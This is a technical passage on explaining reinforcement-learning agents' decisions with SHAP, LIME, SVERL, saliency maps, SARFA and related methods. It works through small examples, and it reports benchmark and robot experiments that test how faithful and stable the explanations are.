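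The causal order was also partly wrong. The target angle affects none of the other features, but the software required it to have a place in the order. The software also treated the joint angles as causes of the gripper opening, which they may not be. For any agent, causes also run in a loop over time. Here, the arm moves the lever, and the lever's new angle affects how the policy moves the arm, so no single order is correct for the whole episode.

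### The policy produces its own background data

Background data matter even when the features are independent and every combination is possible. Suppose obstacles are near in 90% of the background states and, independently, speed is high in 10%. For the policy that brakes only when an obstacle is near and the car is fast, the averages are:

- neither feature known: 0.09
- only "near" known: 0.1
- only "fast" known: 0.9
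- both known: 1

SHAP now gives "near" 0.055 and "fast" 0.855, whereas both got 0.375 when each condition held half the time. The policy and the state haven't changed. "Fast" gets nearly all the credit because high speed is rare in this background data.

An agent's background data change with its policy. Suppose engineers retrain the car to drive more slowly without changing its braking rule, so that it is fast in 10% of states instead of 50%, while obstacles are still near in half of them. For the same emergency stop, the contribution of "fast" rises from 0.375 to 0.675 and that of "near" falls from 0.375 to 0.275. An engineer comparing the explanations from before and after retraining could wrongly conclude that the braking rule had become more sensitive to speed.

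One of the agents in *ReShap* took the same action throughout its recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, and its SHAP values were negligible. Its output in each state equalled its average output, so there was no difference for SHAP to divide among the features. The network may still depend on its inputs, because it might act differently in states it never reached.

Old data can also distort an explanation. Beechey and Şimşek trained their explanation network on states from the finished Mastermind agent and, separately, on states from the agent's training history, which gave larger errors. They then gave more weight to recorded actions that the finished policy was likely to take. This reduced the error, but not to the level achieved with the finished agent's states. Reweighting cannot supply states missing from the history.

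If the agent keeps learning, its explanations can become outdated. When Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks once or twice per agent update, errors rose sharply while the agent was improving fastest. With 10 or 50 updates per agent update, errors stayed fairly low.

Engineers can also choose the background to suit their question. To find out why the car braked this time when it usually passes nearby obstacles without braking, they can use only background states with a near obstacle. If the car is fast in half of those states, "near" gets zero and "fast" gets 0.5. This correctly identifies speed as the difference in this case, but it would mislead a reader who thought the comparison was with all driving.

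### How many background states KernelSHAP needs

KernelSHAP runs the policy once for every combination of a background state and a set of known features, so a smaller background saves a lot of time. Engelhardt and colleagues tested how small the background can be in the first experiment of *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded ten episodes for each of six control tasks, which gave about 1,700 states for the lunar lander and 10,000 for each of the simulated robots. They reduced these to between 1 and 1,000 background states, either by picking states at random or by grouping similar states and using the centre of each group. They explained the same 1,000 states with each background and repeated every run five times.

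The error is the typical difference from the SHAP values obtained with 1,000 background states, divided by the standard deviation of the agent's actions. The table gives the errors with ten background states, calculated from the curves the researchers fitted to their results.

| Task | Features | Action values | Error, random states | Error, group centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
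| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With random background states, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of states. This is the usual rate for an average of random samples, so halving the error takes four times as many states. Group centres represented the data better and gave smaller errors in every task. With five or more background states, the error was well below the normal spread of the SHAP values, and results varied little between the five runs.

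Explaining 1,000 states took minutes for the lunar lander and hours for the larger robots. An hour per 1,000 states is 3.6 seconds per decision. Grouping the states took only seconds or a few minutes, so Engelhardt and colleagues recommend explaining the group centres rather than random states.

The experiment shows that KernelSHAP's estimates converge quickly, but not that they are correct. The reference values also came from KernelSHAP, with marginal substitution and data from the same ten episodes. Any error caused by off-manifold states would affect them too, so the comparison could not detect it. In the wiper example, the credit still depends on the same two impossible states when the background is larger. Group centres could add to the problem, since the average of several real poses may be a pose that the robot never takes.

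### How LIME's kernel width changes the slopes

LIME also runs the policy on altered states that can be off-manifold, although it does not compute v(S). Its slopes depend on the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood.

In the braking example, suppose each flipped feature multiplies a sample's weight by *w*, a number between 0 and 1. The near, fast state has weight 1, the two states with one change have weight *w*, and the far, slow state has weight *w*². The car is then fast in a weighted share of

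(1 + w) / (1 + 2w + w²) = 1/(1 + w)

of the samples, and the share is the same whether the obstacle is near or far. The slope for "near" is the average output with a near obstacle minus the average output with a distant one. With a near obstacle, the policy brakes whenever the car is fast, so the average is 1/(1 + w). With a distant obstacle, it never brakes. The slope is therefore 1/(1 + w), and by symmetry the slope for "fast" is the same.

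With the weighting formula given earlier, exp(−D²/σ²), each flip adds 1 to the squared distance D², so *w* is exp(−1/σ²). A narrow kernel makes *w* nearly 0 and the slopes almost 1, which describes the effect of changing one condition in this state, where removing either would stop the braking. A wide kernel makes *w* nearly 1 and the slopes about 0.5, which describes the average effect over all four combinations. Both answers are legitimate, but readers need to know the kernel width to tell which one the explanation gives.

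For a robot with 27 features, LIME's default width makes *w* greater than 0.9, so the slopes for two features that interact the way "near" and "fast" do would be only slightly above 0.5.

### Why LIME's answers vary, and what helps

A narrower kernel makes LIME's estimates less precise, because most samples then get almost no weight. The table is calculated for an agent with eight features, assuming that LIME draws its default 5,000 samples and flips each feature half the time. The last column gives the number of equally weighted samples that would provide about the same precision.

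| Weight per flip, *w* | Slope in the braking example | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | about 2,150 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | about 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | about 20 |

A linear model with eight slopes and an intercept can change noticeably from run to run when it is fitted to the equivalent of 20 samples. The variation is much worse with 27 features. At *w* = 0.5 the effective number of samples is about 290, and at *w* = 0.1 a handful of samples dominate the fit. Settings that make LIME more local therefore make it less repeatable.

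Explanations can be unstable even without this random noise. Galinkin reviews experiments in which methods that alter the input, such as LIME, gave less consistent explanations after small input changes than methods based on the network's gradients. Another study found that LIME was not robust to changes in the distribution of the data. Both conditions are routine for an agent. Each state differs slightly from the one before, so an operator could see LIME's explanation change while the agent keeps doing the same thing. The distribution of states also shifts whenever the policy changes.

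Taking four times as many samples roughly halves the random noise. Engineers can also run LIME several times with different random seeds and report how much each slope varies. Fixing the seed makes the runs match but only hides the variation. None of these steps removes the effect of the kernel width, so repeating the explanation at several widths is worthwhile. In the braking example, both slopes stay positive and equal at every width, but their size nearly doubles, so only their sign and order are safe to report.

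Running one tool repeatedly also cannot show whether another tool would give a similar explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would score 1). They propose that anyone who publishes attributions should also state the choices behind them, including how the tool represents missing features, what it compares the input with and how it generates altered samples.

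## Explaining the action, the value estimate or the return

Engineers who use the same background data and fill in missing features the same way can still get conflicting attributions if they explain different outputs. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues argued that earlier uses of SHAP on agents were "incorrect or incomplete". They said that attributions for a value estimate are unrelated to the agent's behaviour or performance, and that attributions for a policy explain the agent's behaviour but not its performance. They supported this with examples small enough to check by hand.

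### A grid where north is always best

In one example, an agent starts in the bottom row of a grid two squares wide and three high, and has to reach the top row. It loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 on arrival, without discounting. North is the best move on every square, so the agent can choose it without using its coordinates. It earns a total of 8 points from the bottom row (states 1 and 2) and 9 from the middle row (states 3 and 4).

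Suppose an engineer explains Q(s, north) in state 1, where *x* and *y* are both 1. The agent visits all four states equally often.

| Known coordinates | Possible states | Average Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| *x* | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| *y* | 1, 2 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 |

Learning *y* lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not *x* is known, so *y* gets −0.5 and *x* gets zero. These values explain the prediction correctly, because the bottom row is further from the goal. But observing *y* does not make the agent perform worse, since it would still go north and earn 8 without its coordinates.

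The calculation hides a coordinate from the value estimate, but the estimate is always of the expected return of the original policy, which receives both coordinates. The calculation doesn't account for how hiding a feature from the agent might change its actions and therefore its return.

### A forced block and a road sign

In noughts and crosses, the same method gives zero to features that matter. The agent plays crosses against a perfect opponent and gets −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. With best play it always draws, so V(s) is zero in every state. Suppose the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent must block the third square. Hiding squares never changes the average of V(s), so all nine squares get zero, including the two noughts that force the block.

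Explaining the policy has a different limitation. In the earlier example of the car at the first junction, if both routes are equally short, a road sign that determines which way the car turns gets credit for the action even though it does not affect the return.

Policy attributions also don't reflect how bad the other actions are. In one state of another grid, *x* contributed more than *y* to the probability of the best action, but the two contributed equally to the return. Observing *x* also made the worst action more likely.

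Calling attributions for value estimates "incorrect" seems too harsh. The −0.5 correctly explains a prediction, and Beechey and colleagues later made predictions one of their own three targets of explanation. The mistake is to read such a number as a contribution to performance.

### Attributing the return

Their method for explaining performance is part of a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). It works as follows:

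1. Choose the state *s* to explain and a set S of features that the agent may observe there.
2. Work out how the agent would act in *s* with only those features, by averaging its action probabilities over the states that match them (the conditional substitution described earlier).
3. Make the agent act this way whenever it is in *s*, and let it follow its original policy everywhere else.
4. Set v(S) to the expected return from *s* under this modified policy.
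5. Repeat for every set of features and apply the Shapley formula.

In state 1 of the first grid, v(S) is 8 for every set S, so both coordinates get a contribution of zero. In noughts and crosses, the opponent's two noughts get the largest contributions.

In 2025, Beechey and colleagues worked through a grid where the coordinates do matter. The agent is equally likely to start in state 1 or state 2, which are next to each other in the bottom row. A missing square blocks the way north from state 1, so the agent has to go east to state 2 and then north three times, through states 3 and 4, to the goal. The rewards are the same as before, and the agent loses 1 point for a blocked move and stays where it is.

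The agent spends one seventh of its time in state 1 and two sevenths in each of states 2, 3 and 4. Given no coordinates, it therefore goes east with probability 1/7 and north with probability 6/7. From state 1 it takes seven attempts on average to go east, losing 7 points. It then receives 7 points from state 2, so its expected return is 0. Given only *y*, it could be in state 1 or 2, so it goes east with probability 1/3. It then takes three attempts on average, and its expected return is 4.

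| Known coordinates | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.83 |
| *x* | 6 | 7 |
| *y* | 4 | 6.5 |
| Both | 6 | 7 |
| **Contribution of *x*** | **+4** | **+0.33** |
| **Contribution of *y*** | **+2** | **−0.17** |

In state 2, *y* has a negative contribution, which comes entirely from the case where *x* is hidden. An agent that knows only that it is in the bottom row goes east more often than one that knows nothing, and that move is blocked from state 2. Removing the *y* sensor would not improve the return, because an agent that knows *x* gets a return of 7 with or without *y*.

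This is the local version of the method, which hides features only in the state being explained. The global version hides them in every state. In state 2, hiding both coordinates locally lowers the return from 7 to 6.83. Hiding them everywhere lowers it to 6.5, because the agent also makes blocked moves in states 3 and 4. The global version is better for studying a broken sensor, which usually stays broken for more than one state.

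Both versions measure only how much a feature helps the agent choose actions. As *BXRL* (2026) points out, a feature can strongly affect how the environment behaves and still get zero. Suppose ice slows a car equally on every route, and the car takes the same route with or without it. The ice changes the return, but it gets zero because the car would earn the same return without observing it. *BXRL* proposes replacing the return with a measure of the agent's behaviour, such as how often a car changes lanes.

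### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions compared

The 2025 framework uses the same Shapley formula for all three targets and changes only v(S):

- Behaviour: the probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in S.
- Outcomes: the expected return when the agent acts on only those features in this state.
- Predictions: the average value estimate over the states that match those features.

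Beechey and colleagues apply it to the car at two junctions described earlier.

| Target | Contribution of the arrow | Contribution of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| First junction: turning right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| First junction: return | 0 | 0 |
| First junction: predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: turning left | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second junction: return | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Second junction: predicted return | +0.25 | +0.25 |

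Under conditional substitution, the distance gets as much credit as the arrow, even for a car that steers only by the arrow. Each distance appears with only one arrow, so either reading identifies the junction. If the car actually guesses whenever it can't see the arrow, the arrow gets all the credit, which is +0.5 for turning right at the first junction and +5 for the return at the second. Step 2 of the method calculates the best possible imitation of the policy from partial information, but a real network may behave differently when a sensor fails. An engineer worried about a sensor failing should therefore also test the agent with that sensor disabled.

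A feature's contribution can be positive in one of the three explanations and negative in another. In a small version of Mastermind, the agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The code is AB, the agent guesses AA, and it receives a clue that one letter is in the right place. The clue contributes positively to the agent's next guess and to its return, because it narrows the possible codes. But it contributes negatively to the predicted return, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero correct letters would have left one.

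Attributions for predictions can still help explain behaviour. In a dice game, the agent may re-roll either of two dice and wins if they add up to 10 or more when the game ends. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 contributes −0.22 to the predicted return and the 6 contributes +0.23. The best policy re-rolls the 3 and keeps the 6. In every state of this game, a die has a negative contribution exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. This pattern does not hold in general, since *y* had a negative contribution in the first grid without affecting any action.

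### A convincing explanation of swapped numbers

The 2023 paper also explained a taxi agent that has to pick up a passenger. It reported that the taxi's *y* coordinate contributed more to the return than its *x* coordinate. Its plausible explanation was that an agent that observes *x* but not *y* may try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place and lose an extra 10 points.

The 2025 paper corrects this result. The researchers had accidentally swapped the two contributions and, although they had designed the method, found a convincing reason for the wrong numbers. They say their reasoning was not entirely wrong, but it considered only some of the feature sets that a Shapley value averages over.

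They recommend treating such reasons as hypotheses and testing them, as they did in Minesweeper. Two unopened squares that hid mines had negative contributions to the return. They suspected that observing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They then calculated attributions for the agent's actions and found that each unopened square contributed positively to the probability that the agent would open it, which supported their hypothesis.

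### FastSVERL estimates the contributions with neural networks

Exact SVERL values require a calculation over all states for every set of features, so the four-by-four Minesweeper game is close to the practical limit. FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek published in November 2025, replaces the exact calculations with trained networks.

The first network, described earlier, predicts the agent's action probabilities when some features are hidden. A second network takes a state and an action and outputs every feature's contribution at once. It learns from the same kind of weighted least-squares problem that KernelSHAP solves, but across many states, so it can explain a new state without solving the problem again. Its outputs may not add up to the right total, so the program divides any difference equally among the features. If eight contributions add up to 0.62 instead of 0.70, each one rises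 by 0.01.

Returns are harder to explain, because every combination of an explained state and a set of visible features defines a different modified policy. The 53-state version of Mastermind, with 256 feature sets, has 53 × 256 = 13,568 combinations. A single value network that takes both the state and the feature set as extra inputs avoids having to solve each combination separately. The network can learn from new runs or from stored experience. Stored experience was faster in a test, but it works only if it covers the relevant states.

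In this small game, the mean squared errors for returns and for contributions to the return also fell below 0.01. However, errors built up, so networks trained on another network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values. The researchers prove that, with flexible enough networks and perfect training, the method recovers exact contributions to actions and value estimates. They have no such proof for the return, because deep reinforcement learning methods generally lack convergence guarantees.

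They counted the training updates needed on grids with different numbers of dimensions. This count grew roughly polynomially with the number of states but hardly changed with the number of features. In each of three larger versions of Mastermind, with 24, 30 and 36 features, the network for contributions to actions needed between 710,000 and 790,000 updates. They did not record how much computing power the experiments used, so it is hard to judge how many hours or how much money the training required.

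The final training loss for contributions to the return rose from 0.16 with 24 features to 0.76 with 36. The accuracy of these explanations is unknown because there were no exact values to compare them with. The loss does not measure accuracy directly, since additive contributions cannot match every feature set when features interact.

A shortcut removes the first network. Whenever training needs v(S), the program picks one recorded state that matches the visible features and uses the agent's action probability in that state. Each value is noisy but correct on average. In the small Mastermind game, the shortcut halved the total training needed to explain actions and was as accurate as training with exact values. It saved little training when explaining returns, because the value network takes up most of that training.

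### Does SHAP importance predict the return?

In their second experiment, Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether ordinary SHAP values for an agent's actions show which features the agent needs to perform well. They used one trained agent for each of six control tasks. They calculated SHAP values for 1,000 states and combined them into one importance score per feature, as described earlier. For each feature in turn, they then fixed that feature at its average value, ran the agent for 100 episodes and recorded the average return.

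If the agent needs the features that SHAP ranks as important, hiding them should lower the return most, and the correlation *r* between importance and return should be close to −1. R² is the share of the variation in returns that importance accounts for.

| Task | Features | *r* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 0.826 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.829 | 0.687 |
| Walker | 17 | −0.687 | 0.472 |
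| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 0.310 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 0.281 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.001 |

The relationship is strong for the two simplest tasks and much weaker for the others. For Ant and half-cheetah, importance accounts for less than a third of the variation, and hiding some low-ranked features did more damage than hiding high-ranked ones. The correlations are imprecise because each is based on one agent and a few features. For the lunar lander, which has eight features, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to −0.97.

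Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of cases where hiding a feature with low importance caused a large drop in the return. The robot always fell over or entered a state that ended the episode early. One likely reason is that a feature can have little effect on the action in most states but prevent a fall in a few. Its importance score can then be low because it is averaged over all states, even though a single fall can greatly reduce the return. The researchers suggest that SHAP's inability to handle interactions between features may also be responsible.

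Hiding one feature at a time can miss the importance of features that substitute for each other. The agents often coped when the researchers hid any one of several features, but failed completely when all of them were hidden. An average return can also conceal two very different results. Without the angle of its front tip, the Swimmer agent either swam well or came to a standstill. It could still observe the tip's rotation speed, but this is zero at both ends of each swing, so the agent could not tell which side the tip was on.

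The test fixes a feature at its average, which can create off-manifold states, so part of the drop in return may come from the network's response to unfamiliar inputs.

### Retraining Hopper without one of its features

For Hopper, the one-legged robot, hiding any feature made performance collapse by almost the same amount, so no feature ranking could have predicted the differences. To test whether the task itself requires all 11 features, the researchers trained a new agent for each feature, with that feature set to zero throughout training and testing.

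Eight of the 11 new agents earned roughly 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent. The three that earned less were those without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's rotation speed. Most features were therefore essential to the original agent but not to the task. The original importance scores did not predict the new agents' returns either (*r* = 0.205).

A designer who wants to remove sensors to make a robot cheaper should therefore retrain the agent without them. An operator worried about a sensor failing during a run should test the existing agent with that sensor disabled. SHAP values for the actions cannot replace either test.

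Engelhardt and colleagues still consider SHAP a valuable tool, because they found a significant correlation in most of the tasks and because readable decision trees are hard or impossible to build for such robots. These are fair reasons to use SHAP to decide which features to investigate first, but they don't justify treating a low-ranked feature as unnecessary. The SHAP values for Hopper may still be correct, since they explained the actions, while the experiment measured the return. The researchers considered using the return as v(S) but left this for future work because it needs more computation.

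### Why SHAP values jump

Engelhardt and colleagues warn against misreading the abrupt change in Swimmer's SHAP values. The change occurs because the contributions must add up to the difference between the action and its average, so when the action jumps, at least one contribution must jump too, even if the policy uses that feature in exactly the same way.

Suppose a rotor's setting is always twice the velocity, and both average zero. If the velocity changes from +0.4 to −0.4, its contribution changes from +0.8 to −0.8, but the rule stays the same. To check whether a feature's role has changed, an engineer could compare its contributions at moments when it had the same value. If they differ, the feature's effect depends on other features.

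### What an explanation of a single state leaves out

Even a plot of a whole episode is a series of explanations, each limited to the features of one state. For example, when a car turns left at the second junction, the arrow on the sign there can get credit for the turn, but the first sign, which directed the car to that junction, gets none. SVERL's local explanation of the return has the same limit because it changes how the agent acts only in the state being explained.

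An explanation can credit earlier events if the state records them. In Mastermind, the state includes all previous guesses and their clues. In one position from the largest version, the second, third and fourth guesses were the most influential, and together they were enough to work out which letters the code contained. The first guess had become redundant and had little influence. The features for most robots and vehicles do not include such a complete record.

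Explanations of actions omit delayed rewards, as in the earlier example of the key and the lock. An explanation of the return includes later rewards but combines them with immediate ones into one number. In state 1 of the second grid, the contribution of +4 for *x* comes from avoiding blocked moves straight away. A contribution of +4 from a reward 50 steps later would look the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires a method that splits the expected reward by time step, like those described earlier.

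Agents that use recurrent networks pose a further problem because they carry a memory, stored as numbers, from one step to the next. Suppose such an agent passed a speed-limit sign a minute ago and is still driving slowly on an empty road. If an engineer keeps the stored numbers fixed and hides only current features, the sign gets no credit. If the stored numbers count as features, they may get the credit, but nobody can read what they mean.

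The engineer could instead treat every past observation as a feature, but eight readings over 100 steps would make 800 features. Changing an old reading could also create an impossible history, because the agent might have acted differently and never reached the later states.

Beechey and Şimşek expect their approach to work when the agent can observe only part of the environment, but their experiments do not test agents with memory. An agent can get a short history without a recurrent network by receiving several recent observations at once. The Atari agents in *ReShap* receive four game frames this way, but a network compresses the frames together before the attribution, so the SHAP values cannot show which frame mattered.

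## Post-hoc methods made for agents, and how they compare with SHAP and LIME in tests

Researchers have borrowed SHAP, LIME and BreakDown to explain agents, and have also designed post-hoc tools specifically for them. Like the borrowed methods, saliency maps and SARFA rate the parts of a single state. Other tools show how a state would have to differ for the agent to act differently, pick out important moments from long runs, or trace behaviour to particular kinds of experience.

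### Saliency maps and SARFA

A perturbation saliency map is the kind that comes from altering patches of the image. Greydanus and colleagues' version, a common reference point since 2017, blurs a small circle around a pixel and measures how much the network's outputs change. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, give the score of that circle as

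S = ½ Σ (qₐ − q′ₐ)²

where qₐ is the network's output for action *a* on the original frame and q′ₐ is its output on the blurred frame. The program repeats this across the frame and colours each area by its score.

The sum covers all actions, so a patch can score highly without affecting the agent's choice. Suppose a driving agent has three actions, and blurring the fuel gauge lowers its estimate of Q(s,a) by 2 for each. The score is ½ × (4 + 4 + 4) = 6, although the agent still prefers braking by the same margin.

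Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to avoid this. It first converts the Q-values into probabilities, so that lowering every Q-value equally changes nothing. It then combines two quantities:

- Specificity, Δp, is how much the probability of the chosen action falls when the program alters the feature.
- Relevance is K = 1/(1 + D). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the probabilities of the other actions before and after the change, rescaled to add up to 1.

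The score is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the agent brakes behind a lorry with probability 0.8 and steers left or right with probability 0.1 each. If the program hides the lorry, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35. Δp is 0.5. K is 1 because the balance between left and right hasn't changed, and the lorry scores 0.67. If the program instead hides a barrier in the right-hand lane, the agent brakes with probability 0.3, steers left with 0.05 and steers right with 0.65. Δp is again 0.5, but K falls to 0.60, so the barrier scores 0.55.

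The lower score for the barrier is debatable. SARFA lowers it because the barrier concerns an alternative to braking, but "the right-hand lane is blocked" is a good reason to brake.

Both methods usually alter one area at a time, so they can miss features that substitute for each other. The earlier policy, for example, brakes when either of two conditions holds. When both hold, these methods give each condition a score of zero, while SHAP gives each some credit.

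### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to change in the state for the agent to act differently. Under the earlier rule, the car brakes when the gap in metres is less than twice the speed in metres per second. At a gap of 18 metres and a speed of 15, it brakes, and it would stop braking if the gap grew to 30 metres or the speed fell to 9. Those two values show an operator where the threshold lies, which SHAP values and LIME's default ranges do not.

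Running the policy once is enough to check a counterfactual explanation. But several changes to the state are usually possible, and somebody has to decide which counts as the smallest. A small change may also describe an impossible state, such as a wet road with the wipers off. For agents that act on images, a generative network often has to draw the altered frame, and it may change details that the explanation doesn't mention. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in work on agents.

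### Summaries of behaviour

A summary shows a user moments selected from many hours of play. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Amir and Amir, looks for important states and shows the steps around each one. It rates a state as important if the agent's best and worst actions there have very different Q-values, much as VIPER weights its training states.

Huber and colleagues needed ten Pac-Man states that could stand in for 1,000 when ranking 28 settings of a saliency method. Their results are also evidence of how well a few states can represent a long run. Ten states chosen by a variant of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar states gave nearly the same ranking as all 1,000 (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.96), but only when the variant was set to require very diverse states. With a weak diversity requirement, its choices did worse than random ones, presumably because the most important states in a game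 often resemble each other.

The algorithm relies on the agent's own value estimates. If those estimates wrongly rate every action in a state as safe, the summary is likely to omit that state, although it may be the one an auditor most needs to see.

Summaries can also describe events instead of showing clips. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) analysed two agents that defend simulated computer networks. They simplified the agents' states and actions and tracked important events.

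### Tracing behaviour to experience

Trajectory attribution connects an agent's decisions to the sequences of states and actions that it learned from. An earlier method by Deshmukh and colleagues trains policies with certain sequences missing from the data and attributes any change in behaviour to the missing sequences. TREX adapts this to agents that balance two objectives. Rajapakse and colleagues proceed as follows:

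1. Record 25 episodes of the trained agent for each setting of the user's priorities.
2. Cut the episodes into overlapping segments of 20 steps and group similar segments into clusters.
3. Train a copy of the agent on all the segments.
4. Train further copies, each with one cluster left out, and compare their returns with the first copy's.

If ΔR₁ and ΔR₂ are the relative drops in the two returns after the removal of a cluster, and w₁ and w₂ are the user's priorities, the cluster's influence on the trade-off is

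|w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

For a half-cheetah that gives equal weight to speed and saving energy, leaving out one cluster raised the speed return from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy return from 2,129 to 1,813. Video frames show short, slow hops in that cluster, so the hops seem to be how this agent saves energy. By the formula, the cluster's influence is 0.24. (The paper's table gives 0.49, apparently because it leaves out the weights for this robot.)

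TREX can therefore explain a pattern of movement, which no attribution for a single state can do. Its weak point is that the copy can be inaccurate. For a swimming robot set to favour saving energy, the speed reward of the copy trained on all the data was 36% higher than that of the agent it was supposed to imitate. The largest effect of removing any cluster was 28%, so in that setting the copying error is larger than any of the effects the method is meant to measure. Each cluster also needs its own training run, so the analysis takes a lot of computation.

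### Hiding the features that an explanation rates highly

The correct attribution for a deep network isn't known, so researchers test explanations indirectly. In the most common test, they hide the features that an explanation ranks as important. If the ranking is right, the agent's action should change quickly, and hiding the features ranked as unimportant should make little difference.

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to compare seven methods on four games whose states are lists of numbers. One is a commercial basketball game with 520 features and 52 actions. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent still chose the same action after the researchers set the top-ranked features to zero, averaged over every possible number of zeroed features. A lower share is better.

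| Method | Basketball | Lunar lander | Cart-pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.214 | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.331 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.337 | 0.188 | 0.377 | 0.542 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.326 | 0.203 | 0.268 | 0.631 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.323 | 0.203 | 0.260 | 0.609 |
| LIME | 0.215 | 0.323 | 0.613 | 0.559 |
| SARFA | 0.361 | 0.388 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Blur saliency | 0.364 | 0.382 | 0.556 | 0.584 |

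Integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the state being explained, and GradientSHAP combines this idea with SHAP. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues designed, trains a large set of decision trees to copy the agent and runs TreeSHAP on the trees.

On the lunar lander and cart-pole, every version of SHAP beat the two methods made for agents. LIME did almost as well as the best method on basketball but came last on cart-pole, so its overall rank depends heavily on which games the test includes.

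The comparison favors methods with signed attributions over SARFA and blur saliency, which give only positive values. Xiong and colleagues computed each score twice, ranking attributions by size alone and then with their signs, and kept the better score. Both rankings are the same when all values are positive, so SARFA and blur saliency could not benefit from this choice.

Setting features to zero is also a poor way of hiding them. In the lunar lander, an angle of zero means the craft is upright, so the network receives false information rather than none. This may help explain why, on Flappy Bird, hiding the "important" features changed the action less often than hiding the "unimportant" ones for every method except TabularSHAP.

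A second test in the same benchmark adds a little random noise to the features instead of removing them, and it ranks the methods differently. LIME had the best scores on basketball and the lunar lander, and TabularSHAP was mediocre. On cart-pole, adding noise to the features that TabularSHAP rated unimportant changed the output more than adding noise to the ones it rated important.

This reversal makes sense because LIME's slopes suit tests that make small changes to the inputs, while SHAP's comparisons suit tests that remove inputs. Each method did well on the test that resembles its own calculation, so neither result shows that one method is more faithful in general.

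Both tests check only the ranking and the immediate output. An explanation could pass with badly wrong numbers if they were in the right order. It could also pass without identifying what the agent needs for a good return, which Engelhardt and colleagues measured by hiding features for whole episodes.

### Revealing an Atari frame piece by piece

Huber and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction. They began with a completely hidden frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the frame), starting with the pixels with the highest values in the map. If the map is good, the output for the chosen action should rise quickly. They explained 1,000 states for each of four deep Q-networks that play Atari games.

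They measured both Q(s,a), which largely reflects how promising the whole situation is, and the advantage, which is Q(s,a) minus the average Q-value of all the actions and so reflects the choice between them. They hid pixels both with black and with random noise. The table shows the results for Pac-Man; higher values are better.

| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
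|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur saliency | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| LIME | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

The simplest method, which blacks out one small square at a time and records the change in Q(s,a), was best at finding what mattered for the Q-value, while SARFA was best for the advantage. The Pac-Man maps show why, since none of the SARFA maps examined highlighted the on-screen score, while those from every other method often did. The score helps the network predict its return, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

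How pixels were hidden mattered just as much. SARFA with black circles scored 1.70 when the test also used black, but did worse than a random map when the test used noise. With blurred circles, the results were reversed. On two of the other games, Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat every method in the main comparison at finding what affected the advantage when the test used noise.

LIME was rarely the best method, but on Breakout its three variants did best on most of the measures.

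These conditions are favourable to all the methods, because the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and, among those that took at most three seconds per map, chose ones that did well on this same test. They warn that adjusting the settings until a map looks reasonable, a common practice, can produce convincing maps that don't match the agent's reasoning.

### Randomising the network's weights

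An explanation that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Huber and colleagues tested this by replacing their agents' weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output layer, and comparing each new map with the original.

Most methods passed, but Greydanus and colleagues' blur saliency changed little when the output layer was randomized. This is a serious fault because that layer has the most direct effect on the action. The cause was the formula, which sums over all the actions. Keeping the blur but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the weights. Using black circles instead of blur made hardly any difference.

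LIME passed on two measures of similarity but did poorly on a third, which compares edges. The poor result is probably misleading, because LIME divides the frame into the same patches whatever the network does, so the patches' outlines stay in place even when their scores change.

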